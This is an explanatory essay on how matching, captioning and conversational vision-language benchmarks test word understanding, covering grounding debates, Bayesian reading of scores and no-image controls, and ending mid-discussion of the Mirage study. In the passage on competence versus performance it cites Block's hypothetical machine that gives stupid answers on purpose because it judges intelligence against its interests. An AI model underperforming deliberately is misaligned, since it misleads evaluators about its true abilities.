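# Matching, producing and conversing: three families of vision-and-language tasks and what each can show about understanding words

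## The three families of tasks and how they are defined

Vision-and-language tasks combine pictures with words, such as captioning a photograph, answering a question about it, or following a written instruction inside a simulated kitchen. Researchers use them to train and test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, as chat assistants that accept photographs do. Models that also take in sound and video are usually called multimodal large language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare models on the same items. Good scores on these benchmarks have not settled whether a model understands the words it uses, partly because the benchmarks differ greatly in what a model has to do to earn a point.

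The same photograph can be used in all three families of tasks. Many datasets draw on COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft collection of pictures of everyday scenes, each with at least five captions written by people. Suppose one picture shows a boy in a teal shirt holding a bear in a red one. In a matching task, a model gets the picture with several captions and chooses the one that fits. In a producing task, it gets only the picture and writes a caption. For conversing, *The PhotoBook Dataset* (Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2019) presents a chat game in which two players each have a page of six similar COCO photographs. Some of the photographs appear on both pages, and the players type messages to work out which. In one game, the boy first came up in a long question about his shirt, its colours and the bear, but two mentions later the whole description was "Teal shirt boy?"

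These three uses correspond to the three families of tasks in *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023), a review published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2024. The review covers grounding, the link between a word and the things in the world it applies to. It borrows Wittgenstein's idea of the language game, in which words get their meaning from what speakers do with them, and sorts the field's datasets into discriminative, generative and interactive games.

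### Definitions

In a discriminative task, the model receives an image *I* and a text *t* and must select the target option *c* from a set of candidates *C*. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) introduced the FOIL dataset in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. They replaced one noun in each COCO caption with a similar but wrong one, called a foil, so that a bicycle might become a motorcycle. The model marks a caption as correct or wrong, so *C* has two members. Visual question answering fits this family less neatly because its answers are in principle free text, but Suglia and colleagues point out that the usual implementations have the model choose from a fixed vocabulary of answers. The candidate set also determines the chance level, which is the expected score from random answering. It is one half for FOIL's balanced yes-or-no judgement and one in a hundred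 when there are a hundred candidates.

In a generative task, the model receives an image and produces a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A similarity measure *S* scores how close this sequence is to a target sequence, usually one written by a person. A true caption that describes the bear but leaves out the boy's shirt may differ greatly from a human caption that does the reverse, and the choice of *S* determines how much this difference lowers the model's score.

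The formula covers only one direction, from image to text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces captioning as "a related, but generative, task" next to question answering, also lists image generation among the things vision-language systems do. In image generation, the input is text and the output is a picture. Both tasks involve producing something and then scoring it, so the word "generative" reasonably applies to both.

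The review describes the interactive family in words rather than with a formula. An agent communicates with other agents, or acts in an environment, until it reaches a goal. Suglia and colleagues divide these tasks into situated and embodied games. In situated games, the agent converses about pictures without moving around. In GuessWhat?!, for example, a Questioner has to find out which object in a picture its partner, the Oracle, has in mind, and the Oracle answers only yes or no. In embodied games, the agent moves around and handles things, mostly in three-dimensional simulators. ALFRED supplies written household instructions that take an average of about 40 actions to carry out, and TEACh adds a partner who knows the task and can give directions. A formula would be hard to write for either kind of game, because the model's input at each turn depends on what it did the turn before.

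Alongside the families, the review codes each dataset on five yes-or-no properties:

- The agent is embodied, meaning that it can explore, perceive and act in the environment.
- It selects a single output from given candidates (discriminative).
- It produces a sequence of outputs conditioned on its input (generative).
- It can manipulate the environment and change its state.
- It has to communicate with other agents to solve the task.

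A dataset can have several of these. IQA, in which an agent moves through simulated rooms to answer questions about the objects in them, has the first four.

The coding is useful but untidy. Suglia and colleagues count 50 datasets, but their table has 65 rows. Five rows, including the simulators Habitat and HoME, have only the embodied property, which suggests that the authors coded environments where a task could be set as well as tasks. GuessWhat?!, which they discuss with a worked example, is missing from the table. The generative property is also broader than the generative formula, since a "sequence of outputs" may consist of actions. ALFRED is marked generative for this reason. TEACh is not, although the player who follows directions there also carries out a long sequence of actions, so the omission is very likely a mistake.

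### What each family demands of a model

The table lists the main demands family by family, with an example task for each.

| Family | Demand on the model | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | Recognise objects | FOIL: decide whether a caption that may contain one wrong noun fits the picture |
| Discriminative | Bind properties to the right objects | Winoground: match pictures to captions that differ in how the same words are arranged |
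| Generative | Choose what to say | COCO captioning: describe a photograph in a sentence |
| Interactive, situated | Ask | GuessWhat?!: find the partner's object through yes-or-no questions |
| Interactive, situated | Remember earlier turns | PhotoBook: recognise "Teal shirt boy?" as the boy from two rounds ago |
| Interactive, embodied | Act | ALFRED: carry out a household instruction in a simulator |

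The demands build on one another only loosely. Writing a good caption requires recognising objects, the demand in the first row, so a bad caption may come from poor recognition or from poor judgement about what to mention. But ALFRED does not require asking questions, because there is nobody to ask. A task designed to test an ability may also contain items that do not require it. Suglia and colleagues cite work showing that few of the conversations in Visual Dialog, a dataset of conversations about photographs, required using the earlier turns.

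### Cases that fit badly

Some datasets are hard to place in one family. In one FOIL task, the model receives the picture, the faulty caption and the wrong word, and has to supply the right one. Most people would call that production, but Shekhar and colleagues turned it into selection "for efficiency reasons" by having the model pick from the nouns that the dataset replaces (73 in the test set) instead of a vocabulary of more than ten thousand words. In *FINEMATCH* (2024), the model lists every mismatched phrase in a caption and writes the corrections itself, so the task belongs to a different family even though it requires nearly the same skill.

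Shekhar and colleagues also tested a captioning model on FOIL's yes-or-no task. They removed each word of the caption in turn, had the model predict a replacement, and compared the probability of the new caption with that of the original. If the original was more probable than every alternative, they counted the model's output as "correct", and otherwise as "foil". Researchers can therefore test a captioning model on a selection task by converting its probabilities into choices.

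Visual Dialog seems the clearest case of conversation. To collect the data, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, paired online workers in a live chat. One saw only a caption and asked questions to help imagine the scene, while the other saw the photograph and answered. Each pair exchanged ten questions and ten answers. The model receives the image, the earlier questions and answers from such a chat, and a new question, and has to reply in free text. For scoring, however, it sorts a list of candidate answers, and the score depends on how high it places the human's answer. One of the measures, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by that position, so fourth place scores 0.25. Das and colleagues chose ranking because it allows objective evaluation of each response, and they trained both models that generate answers and models that only rank them.

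Suglia and colleagues discuss Visual Dialog under interactive games but code it as discriminative and generative, not as interactive. Both decisions are defensible, because the people who made the data were interacting but the model is not, since the next question in the record stays the same whatever the model answers.

ReferItGame has the reverse problem. Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues (2014) built it as an online game for two players. Player 1 sees a photograph with one object outlined in red and writes a referring expression, a phrase meant to pick out that object among others, such as "man in red shirt on horse". Player 2 sees the same photograph without the outline and clicks on the object the phrase describes. If the click is correct, both players score and they swap roles. The researchers used the 130,525 expressions from the game to build a program that generates referring expressions,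 so the review codes the dataset only as generative. But a model playing as Player 1 would be producing text, a model playing as Player 2 would be selecting a location, and two models playing together would be interacting.

When no second person was online to play the game, Kazemzadeh and colleagues let a program take Player 2's place. It compared the new phrase with stored phrases for the same object by the words they had in common, and repeated the click that had gone with the closest match. Nothing changed for Player 1, but the score now depended on a similarity measure of the sort that defines generative tasks instead of another person's click, so a clear phrase in unusual words could fail.

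PhotoBook is marked only for interaction with other agents. However, the models that Haber and colleagues trained on it never played the game. They received part of a human chat and had to identify the photograph under discussion, which is again a selection task. Researchers only later studied how vision-language models themselves build common ground (what partners know they share) in such a game, as in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025).

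In all these cases, a task's family depends on whether one looks at data collection, model output or scoring. People may have interacted to create the data and the model may produce text, but the score may still come from a ranking.

Before introducing the families in their review, Suglia and colleagues list three kinds of game, which they connect with Luc Steels's Talking Heads experiments. In guessing games, an agent identifies an unknown object in a scene; in action games, it carries out a command; and in descriptive games, it describes what it observes. They present their own families as following from this list. Descriptive games match the generative family, and action games match the embodied half of the interactive one. Guessing games have no such counterpart, because marking a caption as wrong does not involve guessing an object, and GuessWhat?!, a guessing game by name, is placed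 in the interactive family.

### Skill or output format

Suglia and colleagues say in their introduction that they categorise games by the "skills and capabilities required to solve them", but in their discussion they say they divided them according to "the way the output was generated". The second description fits their grouping much better. The two versions of word correction require the same skill but belong to different families. The discriminative family, meanwhile, includes both NLVR, where the model checks sentences about number and position against an image, and the Hateful Memes challenge, where it has to detect abuse that may depend on the pairing of picture and text. These two tasks have little in common except that the answer comes from a fixed set.

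Output format does not account for the interactive family, though. Whether a model selects or produces is a separate question from whether its output affects what it receives next. A PhotoBook player both produces and selects in one game, writing messages and then labelling each photograph as common or different. A cleaner scheme would classify each task on both questions, and the five coded properties, despite their lapses, already come close to doing so.

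Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, sort benchmarks by skill more directly. Their four levels run from recognising objects, through applied logic and expert knowledge, to embodied, social and creative tasks. They treat skill separately from other axes, such as the reliability of the score and the cost of running the test, and observe that deeper skills cost more to test and often yield less reliable scores. This matters to anyone considering abandoning multiple choice, because a choice from a list can be marked the same way every time, while a long exchange with a partner may go differently on the second attempt.

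A drawback of sorting by skill is that someone has to decide which skill each item needs. *OmniTaskonomy* (2026) assigns benchmark items to 25 capabilities by having three vision-language models vote, and keeps the 9,444 items on which at least two agree. Human reviewers agreed with 97.4% of the labels on which they gave a definite judgement. This supports the labels only up to a point, because the reviewers saw the proposed label and could accept it, which is easier than labelling from scratch. Agreement about which skill an item tests also does not show that a model used that skill to answer correctly. Sorting by output format requires no such judgement, because the format is evident from the test.

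In *From Images to Tasks*, Ye, Counts and colleagues (2026) analysed 42,617 conversations from August and September 2024 in which people uploaded an image to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They derived ten capabilities in three layers (perception, cognition and generation), and about 74% of the conversations needed more than one. For each combination of capabilities, they then divided its share of tasks in 253 published benchmarks by its share of the conversations. The ratio was 3.12 for recognition combined with reasoning, so benchmarks over-represent it about threefold. It was 0.22 for applying knowledge and writing a text, the most common combination in real use. The benchmarks are concentrated on tasks where an image leads to a fixed answer.

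The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the labels are based on machine-written summaries of at most 50 words and the conversations are two years old. Ye and colleagues did find the taxonomy stable on a separate set of ChatGPT conversations. But it is odd that none of their ten capabilities covers interaction, such as asking a good question back or remembering what the user said earlier, since every session was a conversation.

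The families once described different systems, but they now classify tests. For GuessWhat?!, the original researchers trained separate models to ask questions, answer them and guess the object. According to the review, VLP, a model from 2020, was one of the few that could handle both question answering and captioning. A present-day assistant can select a caption, write one and discuss the photograph using the same trained network, so a researcher can give one model all three kinds of test with the same picture. If that model picks the right caption for the boy and the bear but then fails to find them in conversation, a difference between systems can no longer explain the failure.

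### The claim that interaction matters most

Suglia and colleagues argue from their survey that interactive tasks are the most important for future work, because they come closest to language games, and that physical embodiment is essential for understanding situations and events. Their reasons are plausible enough. Speakers who have different information must talk to settle what they are referring to. An agent that only moves around never finds out what its actions do to objects, whereas one that slices an apple makes a change it cannot undo. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?*, reach a similar view for a different reason. They object to the reliance on multiple-choice questions, where models tend to guess when they should admit that a picture is ambiguous, and they call for interactive evaluations that test how a model responds and adapts.

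The review surveys datasets and about fifty models, mostly from 2015 to 2022. It contains no experiment comparing the three families, so it does not demonstrate the claims above. Its argument for interaction rests largely on a theory of meaning.

The conclusion also combines two claims, that models learn the meanings of words better through interaction and that interactive tests better reveal whether a model has learned them. One could be true without the other. For example, a model might learn the meaning of "slice" from millions of captions and still demonstrate it best in a simulated kitchen. The claim about testing is easier to check with existing benchmarks. Interactive tests support it when they reveal failures that selection and description tests on the same material miss. The claim is weaker to the extent that scores on those simpler tests already predict how a model will do with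 a partner or in a kitchen.

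## Arguments about what a test of word understanding can show

Saying that a model understands a word can mean several things. Someone who understands "teal", for example, can pick the teal shirt out of a pile. They also know that a teal shirt is not a red one, even if they have seen neither. They can ask for the teal shirt in a shop and get it. If the shop assistant keeps calling it "the greeny one", they can switch to her term.

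### Four abilities

In *Lexical Competence* (2003, first published in 1997), the philosopher Diego Marconi distinguishes referential competence, the ability to apply words to things in the world, from inferential competence, which concerns the relations of words to one another. He held that these are separate abilities in people. Research on patients with brain damage supports him, although *Inferential and referential competence*, a later article on his theory, still describes the neural basis of inferential competence as puzzling. If a person can have one ability without the other, there is little reason to assume that a model with one also has the other. Inferential competence is also not the same as knowing definitions. García Velasco (2007), in *Lexical Competence and Functional Discourse Grammar*, doubts that speakers share detailed definitions of most words, so a fair test should check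 what a model can infer from "teal" rather than whether it can define the word.

Wittgenstein's best-known language game, in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), depends on using a word to get something done. A builder calls out "Slab!" and his assistant brings him a slab. An assistant who could point to slabs but never fetched one would not have learned the game.

Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described the fourth ability, adjusting to a partner, in 1991. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, quote their central point, that in conversation "the participants try to establish that what has been said has been understood". What they establish becomes part of their common ground. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, a term also used for the link between words and things, and the shared name has caused a good deal of confusion. The two are related,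 because two people can connect "teal" to slightly different ranges of colour and then need some back-and-forth to find out whether they mean the same shirt.

The families of tasks differ in which of these abilities they could in principle test.

| Ability | With the word "teal" | Families that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the word | Choose the photograph with the teal shirt | All three |
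| Drawing inferences | Judge that a teal shirt is not red | All three, and no image is necessary |
| Getting something done | Fetch the teal shirt on request, or get a partner to fetch it | Interactive; generative only if a listener acts on the output |
| Adjusting to a partner | Switch to "the greeny one" when the partner does | Interactive |

Inference can confound tests that use pictures to check whether a model can apply words to things, because inference needs no picture. A model that knows from text that bananas are usually yellow can answer a question about the banana in a photograph without applying "yellow" to anything in it. Adjustment needs a partner who reacts, which a transcript can't provide. The models that learned from PhotoBook's recorded chats could therefore at most recognise a shortened description that two people had already settled on.

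### Whether words need a link to perception

Most of the philosophical argument is about whether a system could have the second ability without any of the first, and whether that would count as understanding. The modern version starts with symbolic AI, which uses programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in such a program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. This is the symbol grounding problem. His illustration, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, is a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of other unknown words. The learner could become very quick at looking words up and still not know which one applies to horses.

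Harnad's answer was to tie some of the symbols to perception. He proposed iconic representations, which preserve the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and categorical ones, which keep only the features that stay constant across a category and so help to tell its members from other things. Only some words need this link to perception. In a passage that Suglia and colleagues quote, he imagines someone who has learned to identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. Given the description "horse & stripes", that person could identify a zebra the first time they saw one. This seems to me the strongest part of his case, because it explains how a modest number of words linked to perception could support a much larger vocabulary. It also leads to a testable prediction that a model with the right links for the parts should be able to apply an unfamiliar combination to a picture.

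Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a sensory representation is still a representation. Connecting the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse does not explain why the image is about horses. Anyone who answers that the image resembles horses must then defend the claim that resemblance makes it about them.

Another reply is that speakers often refer to things they have had no contact with. We can talk about the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano because we belong to a community with a history of using those names. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, hold that a language model trained on the community's texts may inherit reference in much the same way. These examples show that no particular word needs its own perceptual link, but not that a speaker could manage without any such links, since everyone who talks about Andromeda has seen plenty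 of other things.

### The octopus and the postage stamp

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, the set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use the expression *e* to convey the communicative intent *i*. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. An intent, such as wanting the window open, concerns something outside language, so a system given only expressions has not received the intents paired with them.

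In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus, which has no idea what a rope or a coconut is, replies "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

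Bender and Koller add that the octopus could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical objects. They think this discriminative task directly exposes what the octopus lacks. They also predicted that a system that learns only from form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

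Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current models often answer the catapult question plausibly. Developers also train these models on people's ratings of their answers and often on images, whereas the octopus learned from text alone. Still, it now looks much less likely that a conversation about coconuts would reveal that a system had never encountered one.

Bender and Koller also never aimed their argument at vision-language models. They accept that a system could learn meaning from text plus other data, to the extent that the data contain the communicative intent. Captioned photographs are data of this kind, though perhaps not very good data. In research they review, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new label from a person who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. A caption on the internet is closer to the voice behind the screen.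 But these findings are about human infants, and a model trained on millions of captions may learn meaning another way.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the premise that reference is the key to meaning, which they say Bender and Koller assume but never show. "Justice" has no object to point to, and nobody has built an aphid-sized accordion, yet both expressions are meaningful. We would accept a postage stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house for posting very large parcels, or one that ants made out of pheromones. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, so a catalogue of stamps cannot fix the concept. The concept depends, roughly, on people paying for a stamp and attaching it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. Its meaning lies largely in its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers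 call this approach conceptual role theory.

Text could teach a model how concepts relate because people who have those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Their best evidence comes from colour. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space, so that words for similar colours lay close together. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a 2020 language model, a few colour words with their numerical codes for red, green and blue, and it produced good codes for colours not among the examples. If a model already represents where teal lies relative to green and blue, a few labelled colours may be enough for it to produce teal's code. This is a small step from inference towards application, although the code is a set of numbers, not a colour that anyone has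 seen.

Against this, Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and something has to pick out the one that fits our world. "Left" and "right" make the difficulty vivid. Swap the two throughout everything a model has learned and nearly all the relations still hold. (Nearly all, because most people are right-handed, and text is full of lopsided facts like that. How far such facts pin the network down is an open question, and partly an empirical one.)

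Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks some aspects of the concept, such as physical appearance, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. Both sides therefore agree that the octopus could not find the coconut, but they disagree about whether inferential competence without referential competence counts as meaning. In a 2022 survey that asked a similar question, about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

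### Whether pictures supply the link

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that adding images settles whether a system understands words. They separate five things that people call grounding. A word may be linked to the world (referential), to sensory or motor representations (sensorimotor), to other words (relational), to a partner's usage (communicative) or to a store of facts (epistemic). They argue that only referential grounding lets a system do more than define words by other words, since the other four kinds connect representations to more representations.

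The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for grounding. The system's internal states must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. The second condition makes error possible. Cells in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges can make errors because detecting edges is their function, while smoke carries information about fire but has no such function, so it cannot be in error.

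On this account a text-only model can qualify. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it, and when developers fine-tune a model to give accurate answers, they select internal states for representing the world correctly. Training on images is not always enough. CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, is trained only to match photographs with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the right function. They also deny that a body is enough. A language model that translates "bring me an apple" into commands for a robot gains nothing if the robot's successes and failures never feed back into its training. They do accept a simulated agent that Hill and colleagues trained in 2020, which heard the name of an unfamiliar object once ("This is a dax") and earned a reward for picking up the right object on request. In a later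 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat robot models trained on images, language and actions together as more promising than earlier systems, since some of their states survive training because they help the robot succeed.

Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning, a marginal procedure that does not explain why the models are impressive, should determine whether they have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and meaning are separate questions. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding gains us if it is not evidence of understanding. This is a fair question, since Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly decline to say whether the models understand anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the models borrow their connection to the world from the human raters. He takes grounding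 to be something that living organisms achieve through experience, and holds that no evaluation conducted in language can distinguish it from sufficiently powerful mastery of language.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. It would give the same answers as the trained model to every question, but because it has no training history, its states are about nothing on their account. If they are right, no score in any of the three families can establish referential grounding in their sense, because one has to know how the model was made. A score can bear on referential competence in Marconi's sense, which is the ability to apply a word correctly.

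### Whether behaviour can settle it

The philosopher Ned Block had made a similar argument against conversation tests in 1981. His paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* rejects the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever the other party types. Block imagines a machine that stores every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. This set is finite because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. Programmers choose which conversations to keep, perhaps those in which the replies are ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that match all three lines so far, and it continues this way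 for the hour. The machine always replies sensibly, but Block holds that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that the wit in its replies is the programmers'.

He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but we learn nothing from them about the man's own skill at chess.

An obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He estimates that an hour's conversation would require roughly 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are giving an account of what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be possible to refute it. They could amend the account to exclude machines that need such an explosion of memory, but that would make intelligence depend on internal processing, which is what he set out to prove. A later reply, *Behaviorism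 and psychologism*, disputes this and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

I think Block is right that understanding cannot be defined as giving good answers, but this matters less for testing than it first appears. Testers can still use good answers as evidence of understanding, and no actual model has stored every possible conversation. However, a model can easily memorise the answers to a published benchmark of a few thousand questions if they were in its training data, and on those questions it can behave much like Block's machine.

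Researchers can also examine a neural network's internal activity. Othello-GPT learned only to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found directions in its internal activity that encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or empty. When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. A stored list of games would not produce this change. This kind of analysis is much easier for a board with 64 squares than for a word like "teal", so for most words researchers still have to rely mainly on behavioural tests.

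### How a score counts as evidence

Block's machine is an extreme case of a rival explanation, something that lacks understanding and produces the right answers anyway. The everyday case is a model that relies on a shortcut. A good score supports understanding only so far as a model without understanding would have scored lower. Let *p* be how strongly one believes, before the test, that the model understands the word. Let *a* be the probability that a model with understanding passes, and *b* the probability that a shortcut user passes. After a pass, the belief should be

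*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose that *p*, the prior probability that a model understands the words, is 0.5, and that a model that understands them passes the test with probability 0.9. If a model that uses a shortcut passes with probability 0.8, a pass raises the probability of understanding only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53. If the shortcut model passes with probability 0.3, a pass raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. The difference comes entirely from the shortcut model's chance of passing.

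The same arithmetic works for failures, with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* in place of *a* and *b*. The numbers in the table are invented, and each row starts at even odds.

| Test | Understanding model passes | Shortcut user passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to pass by shortcut | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Hard to pass by shortcut | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
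| Hard for everyone | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Adding more questions of the first kind strengthens the evidence slowly. Ten passes on separate tests of this kind would raise the belief to 0.76, about as far as a single pass on the second kind, if the ten results are independent. If one shortcut works on all ten, the last nine passes add almost nothing. A benchmark with a hundred thousand questions can therefore provide weaker evidence than one with a few hundred well-made questions.

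Lowering *b* is largely a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Bender and Koller cite two tests that turned out not to measure the reasoning in their titles, both involving BERT, a Google language model from 2018. BERT did unreasonably well on a test of reasoning about arguments until Niven and Kao (2019) added items that negated one part of each original. The words that had given away the right answers then appeared equally often in right and wrong ones, and BERT fell to chance. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that BERT relied on how much the two sentences overlapped, and it scored well below chance on items designed to make that shortcut fail. In visual tests, a no-image control gives a rough estimate of *b* for one family of shortcuts, those that don't use the image.

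A test can also lack validity because it covers too little. Even if FOIL, which swaps one noun for a similar one, had no shortcuts, it would test only the ability to apply nouns. Calling a good score on it "language understanding" would credit the model with three further abilities that FOIL doesn't test.

A low score can reflect poor performance without a lack of competence. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Block makes a related distinction between a capacity and a disposition. A paralysed person keeps the capacity to answer sensibly, and an intelligent machine might give stupid answers because it believes that acting intelligently is against its interests. Low scores more often have ordinary causes. A model may misread the required answer format, or receive the photograph at too low a resolution. In ALFRED, where carrying out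 an instruction takes dozens of actions, a model may know what "slice" means but get stuck on the way to the knife. The third row of the table shows this case. A pass would be strong evidence that the model understands the word, while a failure only lowers that belief from 0.5 to 0.39.

A failure needs as much scrutiny as a pass, because a model that understands a word might still fail a test of it. One way to check is to change something unrelated to the word, such as the answer format, and run the item again. If the model then succeeds, the first failure was mostly due to the format.

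Philosophical positions affect the starting probability, *p*. Someone persuaded by Bender and Koller might set *p* at 0.1 for a text-only model, and a pass on the second kind of test would then raise their estimate only to 0.25, though further evidence could still change their mind. Someone else might think that understanding requires a particular history or conscious experience, and that a model without it would answer just as well. For that person *a* equals *b*, so no result on any of these tests will change their estimate.

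The most useful advice in Bender and Koller's paper may be to evaluate models of meaning across tasks. A word's standing meaning does not depend on the task, so a system that has captured it should do well on several. A shortcut usually works in only one format. For example, a pattern in the wrong captions of a multiple-choice test can help a model choose the right caption, but it does not help the model write one or work out which shirt a conversation partner means.

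## Matching tests with and without the image

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses the pictures in a matching test is to run the test again without them. If the score barely changes, a shortcut that needs no picture can explain most of the score. Researchers have applied this no-image control mainly to visual question answering and visual entailment.

### How the two tasks work

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What colour is the boy's shirt?", and returns an answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced the task in *VQA*, with about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. They kept questions and answers open, but pointed out that a program could still mark the answers, because many contain only a few words or fit into a multiple-choice list.

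In an early system, one neural network turned the photograph into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for the question. The system multiplied the two lists entry by entry, and a classifier used the result to give a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. A current model usually reads the question with lettered options and writes a reply, and a program picks out the letter from it.

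Scoring a multiple-choice answer only requires comparing the model's letter with the correct one, so a benchmark can have hundreds of thousands of questions, and nobody has to decide whether "greenish" is close enough to "teal".

The hard part is writing wrong options that a model can't rule out without understanding the picture. For *MicroVQA*, Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) had 12 biologists write 1,042 questions about microscope images, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each, and used a language model to turn them into multiple-choice items. OpenAI's GPT-4o then got 93% right without the images. Many of the wrong options contradicted general biology or were vaguer than the right one. After a second program rewrote the options to remove such shortcuts, the best model scored 53% with the images.

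In visual entailment, the model receives a picture and a sentence and chooses one of three labels. *Visual Entailment* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2019) defines the label as "entailment" if the picture gives enough evidence to conclude that the sentence is true, "contradiction" if it gives enough to conclude that the sentence is false, and "neutral" otherwise. For the photograph of the boy with the bear, "A child is holding a toy" would be entailment, "The child is asleep in bed" contradiction, and "The bear was a birthday present" neutral. The third label makes the task harder than a yes-or-no question because the model also has to identify cases where the picture doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

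Xie and colleagues built their dataset, SNLI-VE, from an older one that contained no pictures. Online workers had read captions of photographs and written sentences that followed from each caption, contradicted it or did neither (neutral). Xie and colleagues replaced each caption with its photograph and kept the label. This saved labelling work, but a photograph shows more than its caption mentions. If the caption mentions only a boy with a bear, "The boy's shirt is teal" is neutral, but a photograph showing the teal shirt makes it true. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) cites a later check that found 39% of the neutral labels in the validation and test sets to be wrong. A program that scores answers against these labels is consistent, but it marks some correct answers wrong.

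### Language habits in the older datasets

In the first VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is". A program that always answered "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. The people who wrote the questions could see the photographs, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, rebalanced the dataset to counter this. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. Workers could not find a suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that was not yellow.

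A model that Goyal and colleagues trained on questions alone scored 48.2% on the original dataset and 43.0% on the balanced one, which became VQA version 2. The winner of the 2016 competition, which also used the images, scored 60.4% and 59.1%. Balancing the dataset therefore widened the gap from 12 points to 16, but a model could still score 43% without the images.

Xie and colleagues knew that the sentences in their source dataset tended to reveal the label, so they also trained a model on the sentences alone. It reached 66.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for their best model with images and 33.3% for chance. Tests built on foils also need a text-only baseline.

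### What frontier models score without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran the no-image control on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used six benchmarks: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medical examination questions), Video-MME and Video-MMMU (both video), and MMMU-Pro (college-level questions from 30 subjects). In the runs without images, the prompt stayed the same and still referred to the image.

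Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over the benchmarks. Scores for individual benchmarks, averaged over the models, ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

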